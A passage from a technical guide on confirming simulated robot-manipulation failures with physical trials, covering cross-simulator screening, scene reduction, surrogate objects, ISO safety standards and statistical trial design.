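Suppose the developer runs each candidate scenario 20 more times and keeps those that fail at least ten times. A scenario with a true failure rate of 10% in simulation will almost never be kept, and one with a 60% rate will be kept 87% of the time. A scenario with a 40% rate will be kept only 24% of the time, so the threshold should be lower if such failures would matter on the robot. To save computing time, the developer can drop scenarios that don't fail in the first five runs. This removes 59% of the scenarios with a 10% failure rate and only 1% of those with a 60% rate.

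Reusing a saved seed does not guarantee the same run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* describes a simulated rover that steers by camera. When the computer is busy, the rover's neural network takes longer to process an image, so the rover captures the next image at a different point on the track and steers differently. Message delays and rounding in the physics calculations also add variation. The paper cites earlier work in which up to 74% of driving tests in some setups switched between passing and failing when repeated.

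The developer can repeat one seed ten times to find out how much the simulator contributes to differences between runs. If the policy's random draws are fixed, any differences come from the software around the policy. A failure that appears only when the computer is overloaded is probably an artifact of the test setup, unless the robot's own computer has similar delays.

### Varying the physics within measured limits

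A neighbourhood test varies object positions by the error a person makes in placing them. The developer can vary other uncertain quantities over ranges measured on the real setup. For example, a can on a tilted board starts to slide at an angle whose tangent equals the coefficient of friction. If it starts to slide between 22 and 27 degrees in repeated tests, the coefficient is between 0.40 and 0.51. A scale gives the mass, video shows the delay between a command and the arm's movement, and repeated calibration shows how precisely the developer knows the camera's position.

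The ranges should be no wider than the measurements justify. In ROBOGATE, Kim varies friction from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 0.05 to 2 kg and the camera's tilt by up to 5 degrees. Ranges this wide help map where a controller works, but a failure at a friction of 0.05 is not evidence of how the controller will handle a can whose friction is at least 0.40.

Placement error changes with every physical run, but the can's friction stays roughly the same. Suppose the simulated policy always fails when friction is below 0.44 and never fails above it. If the developer samples friction uniformly from 0.40 to 0.51, the policy will fail in about 36% of simulated runs. On the physical robot, though, it will fail nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the can's actual friction. The developer should therefore run several seeds at each friction value and examine the results for each value separately. If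 the failure rate changes sharply within the measured range, a more precise friction measurement may be enough to predict whether the real policy will fail, without a robot trial.

Randomizing the physics cannot expose a fault that is present at every setting. Zhou and colleagues made the can in their PhysX test ten times heavier, and it still flew out of the basket almost as often. Switching to MuJoCo exposed the fault, because the can rarely flew out there.

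### Moving a scenario to a second engine

Roboticists have long used a second simulator to filter for behaviours they want to keep. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, evolved a kicking motion for the small humanoid robot Nao in the simulator V-REP, and tried it on the real robot only after it had also worked in another simulator, Webots. This filter is useful because a motion is unlikely to succeed in a badly built copy of the scene. Screening for failures is harder because a policy can easily fail in such a copy, so a faulty copy will appear to confirm every candidate.

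Kim's results show how large this effect could be. A version of the VLA GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of runs on the MuJoCo benchmark LIBERO, but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios in Isaac Sim. Kim presents this as a gap between simulators, but the tasks, objects and layouts also differed, so the result does not isolate the effect of the engine. If a policy always fails in the ported simulation, screening there would keep every candidate, including the false ones.

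The developer should therefore port *control scenarios* first, ideally ones in which the policy succeeds both in the original simulator and on the robot. If the policy fails most of them in the second engine, the port needs repair. Testing only a scripted controller is not enough, because it may not use the camera images. ROBOGATE's scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios.

*Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from the PhysX physics engine to another, Newton, without retraining, and the policy still grasped handles well. The policy uses depth images, which avoids differences in colour and lighting. But the test used a standardized lift after the gripper made contact, so it is weak evidence about whether the two engines simulate slipping the same way.

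Building the second scene is also getting faster. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) describes a toolkit that lets users choose the solver and contact model and edit the physical parameters. With it, coding agents took about an hour to turn a phone video into a simulation of two arms wiping with a sponge.

### What agreement achieved in driving tests

The best evidence on screening with several simulators comes from driving. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping networks in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call "digital siblings". They searched for difficult roads in each simulator, then tested the networks on those roads in the other. They grouped the roads by curvature and number of turns and multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group, so a group scored zero if the car always failed in one simulator but never in the other.

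They compared these scores with failure rates in a digital twin of a 1:16 scale car. For the DAVE-2 network, the combined score correlated at 0.71 with the twin's failure rate, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG alone and 0.58 for Udacity alone. The combination beat both single simulators in four of six comparisons and did worse than both in one.

The product of the two engines' failure rates is useful for ranking candidates, but it does not estimate the real failure rate. If a policy fails 60% of the time in both engines, the product is 36%, although the estimate from each engine is 60%.

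*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines a *simulator-agnostic failure* as one that also occurs when the same test runs in a different simulator with equivalent capabilities. The paper's method, MultiSim, searches for such failures by running each road in two simulators and favouring roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both, by similar distances. It also favours roads unlike those already found.

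The team applied MultiSim to three driving systems, using each pair of simulators from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They then reran three failures from each group of similar roads, five times each, in the simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator.

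The simulators evidently often give different results, since more than half of the failures found in a single simulator did not recur in both of the others. But the comparison favours the methods that use two simulators, because their failures had already occurred in both and had to recur in only one more, while failures from a single simulator had to recur in two.

Requiring two simulators to agree on a failure reduced the share of invalid failures, but did not always increase the number of valid ones found. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators did in the same time. For TCP, a system that also uses planned waypoints, two of the three pairs found more valid failures than any single simulator.

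The share of valid failures also varied greatly between driving systems. When MultiSim searched with BeamNG and Donkey and checked the failures in Udacity, 99% were valid for DAVE-2 but only 26% for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car steers less sharply in Udacity than in the other two simulators, which may explain why Udacity produced many failures of its own. If the car fails on most of the difficult roads in a simulator, that simulator will confirm nearly any candidate, so the 99% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the car fails in Udacity on equally difficult roads that it handled in BeamNG and Donkey.

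The two driving studies show that agreement between two simulators helps predict the result in a third. Neither tested the roads with a physical car, so they don't show how often the failures would also occur with one.

There seems to be no equivalent study in manipulation that takes the failures found by a search and runs them in several physics engines, then on a robot. *RFW-W* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a related test that involves no policy. In it, 200 simulated objects with moving parts were each fixed at the base and left alone for one second, and 99.5% passed in all four simulators tested. Nothing touches the objects in this test, so the result is weak evidence that the simulators would agree about a grasp, which depends on many successive contacts.

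### How much a second simulator should change the odds

Let π be the share of candidates that are real, meaning that the robot would confirm them. Let s be the chance that a real failure survives the second simulator, and f the chance that a false one does. By Bayes' rule,

P(real | survives) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are real failures, and screening keeps 80% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. Then 24 real and 14 false candidates remain, so each remaining candidate has a 63% chance of being real.

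This calculation assumes that the second simulator rarely repeats the first one's errors. Suppose both use the same engine and a fault in it caused 40 of the 70 false failures. If 38 of those 40 survive, along with 6 of the other 30, there are 44 false survivors instead of 14. A survivor then has a 35% chance of being real, hardly better than the original 30%.

| Second simulator | Real survivors | False survivors | Chance that a survivor is real |
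|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Different engine | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Same engine | 24 | 44 | 35% |

RoboTwin and RoboDojo both use PhysX, and Zhou and colleagues found violent ejections in both. A MuJoCo benchmark would therefore be a better check on a RoboTwin failure than RoboDojo would. The driving simulators Udacity and Donkey also share a game engine, Unity.

Two engines can still share errors if the developer copies the same object models into both. A basket whose collision shape has no hollow will be solid in both MuJoCo and PhysX. The developer should therefore rebuild the collision shapes for the second engine where possible, instead of converting them.

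A third simulator with independent errors and the same survival rates would raise the chance to 87%, but only 19 of the original 30 real failures would remain. A team that has already tested some candidates on the robot can run them through the same screen to estimate s and f for its own setup.

### Reducing, grouping and ranking the survivors

A surviving scenario may contain much that has nothing to do with the failure. *Delta debugging* removes parts of a failing test and checks whether it still fails. The classic method runs each shortened test once, which does not work if the outcome varies between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* adapts it for such cases:

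1. Run the original test many times, group the failures by similarity and choose the most common group.
2. Cut everything after the moment of failure.
3. Remove the first half of what remains. In the rover's case, this means starting it further along the track.
4. Run the shortened test 30 times. Use one statistical test to check that it fails about as often as the original, and another to check that the failures are similar.
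5. If both checks pass, cut again. Otherwise, restore part of what was removed.

A faster version first runs each shortened test once. It does the 30 runs when the original failure does not occur in that run, or when confirming the final result.

The study tried shortening tests on the rover and on software that assigns elevators to passengers. The elevator tests covered full days with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers, and the software made random choices. In both systems, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. With the faster version, the rover's median reproduction rate was 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third. Shorter runs probably reproduce failures more often because random differences have less time to build up before the failure. Greater repeatability makes a failure easier to study, but it isn't evidence that the failure is real, because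 shortening a test can also make a simulator artifact more repeatable.

When simplifying a tabletop scenario, there are often more objects to remove than events. Suppose a policy misses the can on a table with six other objects. The developer removes three of them and runs the scene 30 times. If the policy still misses as often and in the same way, those three can stay out. Repeating this might leave only the can, the basket and a bottle, which would suggest that the bottle contributes to the failure. The smaller scene is also easier to build physically. Starting the run halfway through, with the can already in the gripper, is riskier than removing objects because PhysX cannot restore a saved contact exactly.

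Reduction also helps identify duplicates. If 40 candidates all reduce to a bottle beside the can, they probably show one weakness, and testing two or three of them on the robot is enough. The developer should check automatic grouping by eye. In the rover study, one common clustering method split failures into three groups although they varied by only about 5 cm, while another method put them all in one group.

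The developer can then rank the groups by the product of their failure rates in the two engines, and move a group up if its failure would be dangerous. A group with failure rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72, so it ranks above one with rates of 100% and 30%, which scores 0.30.

### Testing some of the rejected candidates

Every screen also discards some real failures, 6 of 30 in the example with different engines. The loss will be greatest where only one simulator models the situation well. For example, MuJoCo's soft contacts can hide jamming in tight insertions, so a MuJoCo screen may reject jams that the search found in an engine with stiffer contacts. A candidate should not be rejected for failing to reproduce in a simulator known to model the relevant physics poorly.

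The developer can measure the loss by testing a random sample of the rejected candidates on the robot. The screen in the example rejects 62 candidates. If the developer tests 20 of them and two reproduce on the robot, this suggests that about 10% of the rejected candidates are real failures, so the screen discarded about six, or a fifth of the total. This estimate is rough, because two out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 32%. Even if none of the 20 reproduced, the rejected candidates could still include eight or so real failures. Combining results from several searches narrows the range, provided the screen stays the same.

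The rejected candidates should get the same number of physical runs as those that passed screening, in mixed order, and the person scoring the runs should not know which candidates were rejected. The developer should also record which test rejected each candidate. If tight-insertion failures that the second engine rejected keep occurring on the robot, the developer should stop using that engine to screen insertions.

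## Building the failing scenario safely with substitute objects

Testing a candidate failure that remains after screening requires building the scene physically, which may call for a sharp knife, a pan of hot oil or a person's hand. The builder has to work out which settings the real scene must match closely and where a *surrogate object*, a safe or cheap stand-in, will do.

### How closely the scene must match

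The tester can find the tolerances in simulation by changing one setting at a time and noting the range over which the policy keeps failing. Suppose it fails whenever the can stands between 10 and 22 mm from a bottle. The tester should aim for 16 mm, which leaves 6 mm on either side. With a placement error of 3 mm (one standard deviation), about 95% of attempts will land in the range, but with an error of 6 mm only 68% will. The same policy may fail with any can between 200 and 400 g, so a kitchen scale is more than accurate enough.

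| Setting | How to measure it | When the tolerance is tight |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | Outlines drawn over the overhead camera image | The gripper has to fit between two objects |
| Size | Calipers | The object is nearly as wide as the open gripper |
| Mass and balance point | A scale, and a ruler's edge to balance the object on | The robot may knock the object, or hold it by one end |
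| Friction | A tilted board covered with the gripper's finger material | The object slips in simulation |
| Stiffness | A known weight hung from the object, and the bend it causes | The robot squeezes the object or pushes it into something |
| Appearance | Photographs from the robot's own cameras | The object is shiny or transparent |
| Timing | Logged commands and video | Something else in the scene moves |

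Timing was the hard part of the pedestrian tests. A motor and pulley pulled the dummy across the road at 1 m/s. Fremont and colleagues wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but their equipment could not do this, and starting it by eye was inaccurate. They redefined the scenario to use a delay instead of a distance. A countdown began when the car moved off, and a person started the dummy when the countdown ended. Even then, starting a quarter of a second late puts the dummy 25 cm behind, which is close to the 27 cm by which one simulated failure broke the safety limit. A team can avoid redefining its scenarios later by searching only over settings that its equipment can control.

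### Laying out the scene with the overhead camera

To draw the outlines that Hickok used for matching layouts, the tester projects each simulated object's footprint into the real overhead camera's view. For a point at sideways distances X and Y from the camera's axis and depth Z below the camera, the position in the image is

u = fX/Z + u₀, v = fY/Z + v₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. The base of each real object should fill its outline. The top of a tall object is a poor guide because it appears further from the centre than the base. With a camera 80 cm above the table, the top of a 10 cm can that stands 20 cm from the centre appears almost 3 cm too far out.

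The outlines will be in the wrong place if the camera has moved. Before every run, Hickok compared the overhead view with a saved reference image. Over all 225 runs, the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by at most 7%. If the 640-pixel-wide image covered 80 cm of table, 2.6 pixels would be about 3 mm, or half the can's 6 mm margin. Hickok also aligned the real arm's joint calibration with the simulated arm's. A one-degree error at the base joint moves a gripper 40 cm away by 7 mm.

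The finished scene will differ a little from the plan, so the tester should measure it and rerun the simulation with the measured values. If the policy succeeds in that simulation, a success on the robot is not evidence that the simulator was wrong, because the physical scene did not match the scenario that failed.

Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the settings recovered from the track logs. They measured the average gap between the car's paths, counting differences in both position and timing. The gap was 0.9 to 1.4 between the track runs and their simulations, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 among the repeated simulations. Setup error explains little of this difference. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator mishandled a slight slope.

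### A bin that was too light

One unmatched property can affect a whole group of tasks. SO-101 Bench counts a run as failed if the bin moves more than 13 mm, and the light real bin easily moved that far. A bin of mass m starts to slide when the sideways push exceeds μmg, where μ is its friction coefficient with the table. With μ = 0.3, a 500 g bin starts to slide at about 1.5 N and a 100 g bin at about 0.3 N.

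On the two bin tasks, the five policies succeeded in 60 of 90 simulated runs and 36 of 90 real ones. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but only three of the nine real ones. Hickok attributes the low real success on these tasks largely to the bin's mass. The bin's mass is probably not the whole explanation, because success also fell on the three tasks without a bin, from 66 of 135 runs in simulation to 43 of 135 on the real robot.

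A light bin can also make a failure seem reproduced when it wasn't, if the policy drops the object in simulation but knocks the bin away on the robot.

The tester can either add weights to the real bin, which tests the candidate as the search found it, or correct the simulated mass and rerun the candidate. Correcting the simulation is usually better because the robot will have to work with the real bin. The same choice arises for the objects that Hickok simulated too small, since an object at 0.8 times the size and the same density has only about half the mass.

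### Choosing a substitute

A surrogate has to keep the properties that produce the failure, and can change the rest.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it changes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-printed copy | Shape | Weight, grip, flexibility, finish | A light copy stays in a grip that the real object would slip from |
| Real knife with the edge removed | Weight, balance, most of its appearance | Cutting | The robot needs more force to cut food |
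| Cool water for a hot or toxic liquid | Sloshing and pouring, if the liquid is about as thin | Temperature, steam | The policy may react differently without steam |
| Beads for a liquid | The weight of a full cup | Flow | The cup can tilt much further before anything spills |
| Artificial hand | Size, shape, skin colour | Softness, movement | It never pulls away, so contact may last longer |
| Crash dummy | Outline, some of its appearance to sensors | Walking, reactions | The policy may not treat it as a person |

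Goel and colleagues printed their reshaped objects in PLA, a stiff plastic. They first divided the plug shapes into convex pieces, as they had for the simulator's collision calculations. This also removed holes and thin surfaces that the printer could not handle.

A printed copy reproduces an object's shape but not its material. One reshaped plug failed because it turned in the gripper when it touched the socket, and whether a plug turns depends on the plastic's friction as well as the plug's shape. The best control is an unaltered object printed in the same plastic. Goel and colleagues also printed the ordinary bottle and screwdriver, so the material cannot by itself explain why the arm did worse with the reshaped ones. The results still may not apply to a soft, full mustard bottle, which deforms when gripped.

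The driving tests used a dummy designed to appear human to the car's sensors. A dummy for measuring injury has to deform like a body instead, so a team may need one target for the policy's cameras and another for the force measurements.

Beads are a tempting substitute for hot coffee because they are easy to clean up. In a cup of diameter D filled to a depth h below the rim, a liquid reaches the rim at a tilt θ given by

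tan θ = 2h/D

Coffee in an 8 cm wide cup, filled to 2 cm below the rim, starts to spill when the cup tilts by 27 degrees. Beads that can rest on a 25-degree slope will not spill until the cup tilts by about 52 degrees. If the policy tilts the cup by 40 degrees, it will spill coffee but not beads. Water is a much better substitute because it spills at the same angle as coffee.

### Working through a kitchen knife

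Suppose that in simulation a policy picks up a 200 g knife by the end of its handle, and the blade swings down towards the table. The fingers are 6 cm from the balance point, so gravity turns the knife with a torque of

mgd = 0.2 × 9.81 × 0.06 ≈ 0.12 N·m

A plastic copy that weighs 50 g produces only 0.03 N·m. If friction in the grip can resist 0.08 N·m, the steel knife will turn and the plastic one will not, so the copy would hide the failure. A copy with metal inside can match the weight and balance point. To check that it also turns as readily, the tester can hang both knives from a pin through the handle and time how long they take to swing:

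T = 2π√(I/(mgd))

Here d is the distance from the pin to the balance point, and I is the resistance to turning about the pin. If m, d and T match, I also matches.

Friction matters more if the policy grips the blade. Two fingers that each press with force N can lift the knife if 2μN is at least the knife's weight, mg. Bare steel with μ = 0.2 needs 4.9 N per finger, but rubber tape with μ = 0.6 needs only 1.6 N. A gripper that presses with 3 N would drop the bare knife and hold the taped one. Any tape should therefore cover only the edge and leave the sides of the blade bare.

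A rubber training knife is flexible enough to be safe, but it may bend where steel would jam or push an object over. The tester can clamp the rubber and steel knives by their handles, hang the same weight from each tip and compare how far the blades bend. The difference hardly matters when the robot lifts a knife off a table, but it does when the robot slides one into a knife block.

The copy must also look like the real knife. Steel reflects the lights and the table, but grey plastic does not. The tester can photograph both knives in place and compare the images using the policy's features, as for a reconstructed scene.

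For most tasks, the best surrogate is a real knife with its edge ground flat and its tip rounded off. It keeps nearly everything the policy's sensors can detect, although it can still hurt someone if it moves fast. Before making any surrogate, the tester can model it in the simulator and rerun the candidate. If the policy fails in simulation with the knife but not with the surrogate, a physical trial with that surrogate cannot test the candidate.

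### What the safety standards measure

The main standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218-1 covers the robot itself, and the second edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) covers complete industrial robot installations, including the tool, the workpiece and the guards. The new edition of ISO 10218-2 does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, not an arm on its own, can be validated as safe for people to share.

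| Document | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Requirements for guards, stops and speed monitoring; limits for contact with people | Consumer and service robots; loads such as acids or molten metal |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Guidance and contact limits for people and industrial robots that share a workspace | Non-industrial robots |
| ISO/PAS 5672:2023 | Methods for measuring force and pressure when a robot hits or pinches a person | Friction, shearing, falls, electrical and chemical hazards |

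ISO 10218-2 now contains most of the requirements that first appeared in ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016). ISO confirmed ISO/TS 15066 in 2022, but a standards catalogue has listed it as due for revision since June 2025.

The limits distinguish two kinds of contact. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, contact is *quasi-static* if the robot clamps a body part that cannot escape, and *transient* if it pushes a body part that can move away. The pressure limits are especially important for sharp edges. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 10 N/cm² over an area of 5 cm², but 500 N/cm² on an edge with an area of 0.1 cm².

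ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes how to measure contact force and pressure with a device that records both. It has separate methods for pinching and impact. It is written for professional robots, but testers may also use its methods on consumer robots where appropriate. It does not cover shearing, so a low reading does not show that a sliding blade would be harmless.

### Protecting people without changing the test

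A barrier is the best first measure because it protects people without changing how the robot moves. If the robot's cameras can see it, the tester should add it to the simulated scene. Someone outside the barrier should watch every run with an emergency stop in hand. The team should check beforehand whether the gripper lets go when the stop cuts power.

Other safety measures can hide the failure under test. At half speed, an arm on the same path has a quarter of the acceleration, so a can that would slip during a fast swing may stay in the gripper. A force limit may stop the arm before it has pushed hard enough to tip a bottle. The limit can also cause a failure, for example by stopping an insertion that needs a firm push. Speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops a robot as a person approaches, would prevent a test of whether the policy touches a hand.

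A tight overhead tether carries part of a humanoid's weight and can prevent the fall that the team wants to study. A slack tether does not affect balance until the robot is already falling. A force sensor in the rope can record when the rope starts to carry weight, and the tester can treat any pull before the fall as interference.

The tester should apply the same limits in simulation and rerun the candidate. If the failure disappears, a robot running under those limits cannot test for it. The team may be able to raise a limit for that trial if its risk assessment allows it, with an instrumented dummy hand on the table and everyone outside the barrier. A second set of trials with every safeguard on then shows whether the complete system prevents the harm. The two results are separate because a safeguard can stop the arm in time without fixing the policy.

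### Recording an intervention as an outcome

Suppose a candidate gets 20 runs, of which six fail, nine succeed and five end when someone presses the stop. If the team discards the stopped runs, the failure rate is 6 out of 15, or 40%. But the true rate across all 20 runs could be from 30%, if all five stopped runs would have succeeded, to 55%, if all five would have failed. The team should report this range and the number of stops.

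Clear rules for stopping a trial can narrow the range. Before the trials, the team might decide that the operator will stop the arm when the blade comes within 5 cm of the dummy's face, and count that stop as a failure. A stop for a snagged cable would count as undetermined. Without a rule, operators may stop earlier in scenes they expect to be dangerous, which would make the candidates look worse than ordinary scenes.

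For each stop, the log should record who or what triggered it, the reason, and the robot's position, speed and measured force. The tester can restart the simulation from that state to see what might have happened next. But the trial is meant to check that simulator, so the tester should not count an undetermined run as a failure just because the simulated run fails.

### Hazards to leave out

Some scenes are too dangerous to build in full, even with a barrier. No trial should put a person within reach of a robot that the team expects to cut, burn, crush or fall on someone. A policy should not handle boiling oil, strong acid, exposed mains wiring or a battery that it might puncture. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* recommends combining large-scale testing in simulation with careful small-scale tests on hardware, and warns that physical props are not fully representative.

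A team can get partial evidence by testing each step of the accident separately. If a simulated policy tips a pan of boiling water towards a person, the team can run the policy with cool water and a dummy in absorbent clothing. This shows whether the policy tips the pan, how much water lands on the dummy and where. The team can then use existing burn data to estimate how serious the injury would be. If the failure involves a knife near a hand, the robot can approach a blunt knife and stop before touching it. This shows whether the robot reaches for the handle or the blade. A separate trial with an instrumented hand can measure the force of contact.

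A report on a test with substitute objects should state which step of the failure the test confirmed. If the robot spills cool water on a dummy in 12 of 20 runs, the test confirms that the policy causes spills, but it doesn't measure how often a person would be burned, because a person might step back and steam from hot water might change what the policy does.

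## Designing physical trials for a policy that fails only some of the time

Once the scene is ready, the tester has to run the policy often enough to tell a real weakness from bad luck. Published robot studies often run too few trials. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition without confidence intervals. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that with 10 trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction. The tester should settle the policy and the scoring rule before starting, because extra runs are of little use if either changes partway through.

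### What to fix before the first run

**The policy version** includes the trained weights and everything between them and the motors. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an early round of carrot-placing trials, a software fault kept the policies' gripper-rotation commands from reaching the robot correctly. The comparison was still valid, but for two faulty systems rather than the policies the team had meant to test. A tester should save the weights, the control software, the instruction and the number of actions the robot carries out per chunk, and restart the trials if any of them changes. Only the policy's random draws should differ from run to run.

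The failure definition needs more detail than it seems to. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of them watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over as it put it down. Two counted the trial as a failure and the third counted it as a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else do the scoring. When the trials test a failure found in simulation, such as a can slipping, the definition should also state whether any failure counts or only that one.

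**The confirmation criterion** sets the number of runs and how many must fail, such as at least 5 of 10. Whether a criterion is strict enough depends on how often the robot fails in ordinary scenarios, so the tester should estimate that rate in a short pilot and then set the criterion before running any candidate.

### Controls, order and scoring

A *control* is an ordinary scenario that the tester runs alongside the candidate. It should have the same robot, objects and instruction, with a layout drawn at random from the ordinary range so that the tester can't choose an easy one. If the simulated policy fails when a can stands 16 mm from a bottle, the control uses the same can and bottle but places them at random within that range. A second control that changes only the spacing between them would show whether the spacing causes the failure.

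The tester should mix candidate and control runs, because the robot and the room change over time. Finger pads wear smooth, and someone may bump a camera. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting layouts, but in none of eight runs from the same layouts after the lab was reorganized. If a tester had run all the controls before the reorganization and all the candidates after it, even a harmless candidate would have looked like a severe failure.

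Gradual wear has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose it raises the failure rate in both scenarios from 10% in the morning to 30% in the afternoon. Running the controls in the morning and the other scenario in the afternoon creates a false difference of 20 points, while mixing the runs across the day gives both scenarios a failure rate of about 20%.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, mixes runs of different policies by grouping trials into bundles. Within a bundle, every policy ran once, in random order, from the same starting layout. The operator restored the layout between runs by matching the camera view to a stored image. For a candidate failure, a bundle could contain two candidate runs and two control runs in random order.

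The operator should restore the scene after every run, even if nothing seems to have moved, and replace objects that dent or become slippery. Without resets, each attempt depends on how the previous one left the scene. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does a series of jobs without resets, therefore advises treating the whole series as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

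The Toyota evaluators did not know which policy was running. Hiding the scenario is harder, because the operator can see the bottle beside the can. But the operator doesn't have to know which layout came from the search, and someone else can score the videos without knowing the simulated result. Separate reviewers on the Toyota team rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the original success score in 2.3% of cases. Even at that low rate, one wrong score can decide whether a candidate reaches 5 failures in 10.

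### How many runs to plan

Suppose the policy fails at rate p₁ in the control and p₂ in the candidate, and p̄ is the average of the two. The number of runs of each scenario needed to detect the difference is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions (a *two-sided* test). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*).

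| Control fails | Candidate fails | Runs of each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 10 |
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |

Detecting a small difference in success rate takes many trials. *Physical AI* gives 356 trials per policy for distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one. A tester with one day on the robot can therefore look only for large effects, and the plan should state the smallest difference the trials can detect.

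After the trials, the tester should report an interval as well as a percentage. For a failure rate p̂ observed in n runs, the 95% *Wilson interval* is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Nine failures in 40 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 38% for the failure rate. *Physical AI* recommends this type of interval or an exact one for rates near 0 or 1, where the usual textbook approximation is unreliable. After zero failures in 20 runs, that approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the policy could never fail. But a policy that fails 14% of the time would still complete 20 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

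Checking by eye whether two intervals overlap is a poor way to compare two scenarios. If the candidate fails 11 of 20 runs and the control fails 4 of 20, the intervals (34% to 74% and 8% to 42%) overlap, but the difference is significant under Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly (p = 0.048).

### Stopping early

A tester who sees the candidate fail its first six runs will want to stop. With an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly and stopping once the result looks significant produces too many false alarms. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%.

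With a fixed criterion such as at least 5 failures in 10 runs, the tester can stop at the fifth failure or the sixth success, because the remaining runs cannot change the decision. This saves about three of the ten runs on average for a candidate that fails either 10% or 70% of the time. But the failure rate in a shortened series is a biased estimate, so a tester who also wants the rate should finish all ten.

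A *sequential test* allows the tester to check after every run by demanding stronger evidence from the start. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE that is simple enough to work by hand. It was designed to compare two policies, but it can also compare one policy in two scenarios. The tester runs the candidate and control in pairs and keeps a score X that starts at 1. After each pair,

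X_new = X_old × [1 + ξ(c − k)]

where c is 1 if the candidate run failed and k is 1 if the control run failed, and otherwise they are 0. The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the tester must set it before seeing the pair. If the candidate is no worse than the control, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop at 20 and conclude that the candidate fails more often, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

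If the true failure rates are 10% and 50%, the score X grows fastest with ξ = 0.8. At that setting, a pair in which only the candidate fails multiplies X by 1.8, a pair in which only the control fails multiplies it by 0.2, and any other pair leaves it unchanged. Six pairs in which only the candidate fails bring X to 34, enough to stop. If there is also one pair in which only the control fails, the number required rises to eight. At those true rates the test takes about 18 pairs on average, only slightly fewer than the 20 in the table. If the candidate fails 90% of the time, it takes about eight. Sequential testing saves the most pairs when the effect is larger than the tester planned for.

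The full N-SCORE method adjusts ξ as results come in and accepts partial credit, such as the share of steps completed. In five hardware comparisons with a budget of 500 runs, it needed 388 runs when scoring only success or failure and 286 with partial credit. However, a candidate may lower the average progress without making the policy fail more often, so the confirmation criterion should still count failures.

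STEP, an earlier test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, handles only success and failure but uses more of the permitted error. Before the trials, software checks every possible combination of counts and marks those at which stopping is safe. It spreads the 5% risk evenly over the maximum number of runs. In the team's experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

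One of those experiments closely resembles a test of a candidate against a control. A single policy had to set a mug upright and wipe up a spill. It failed in 20% of runs with the towel and mug used in training, and in 72% with a checkered towel and a taller mug. The team recorded 50 runs under each condition, but STEP would have reached a decision after 8 to 13 runs of each, depending on the planned maximum number of runs. These results may be slightly optimistic because the test assumes independent runs, and each set of 50 repeated ten layouts five times.

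Sequential tests also assume that failure rates don't drift. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) checked the hardware records of 34 policies for drift and found no significant evidence of it at the 10% level. A test with an actual false-alarm rate of 10% would have flagged about three of the policies by chance, so theirs may be too conservative to detect small drifts.

### Many candidates or many repeats

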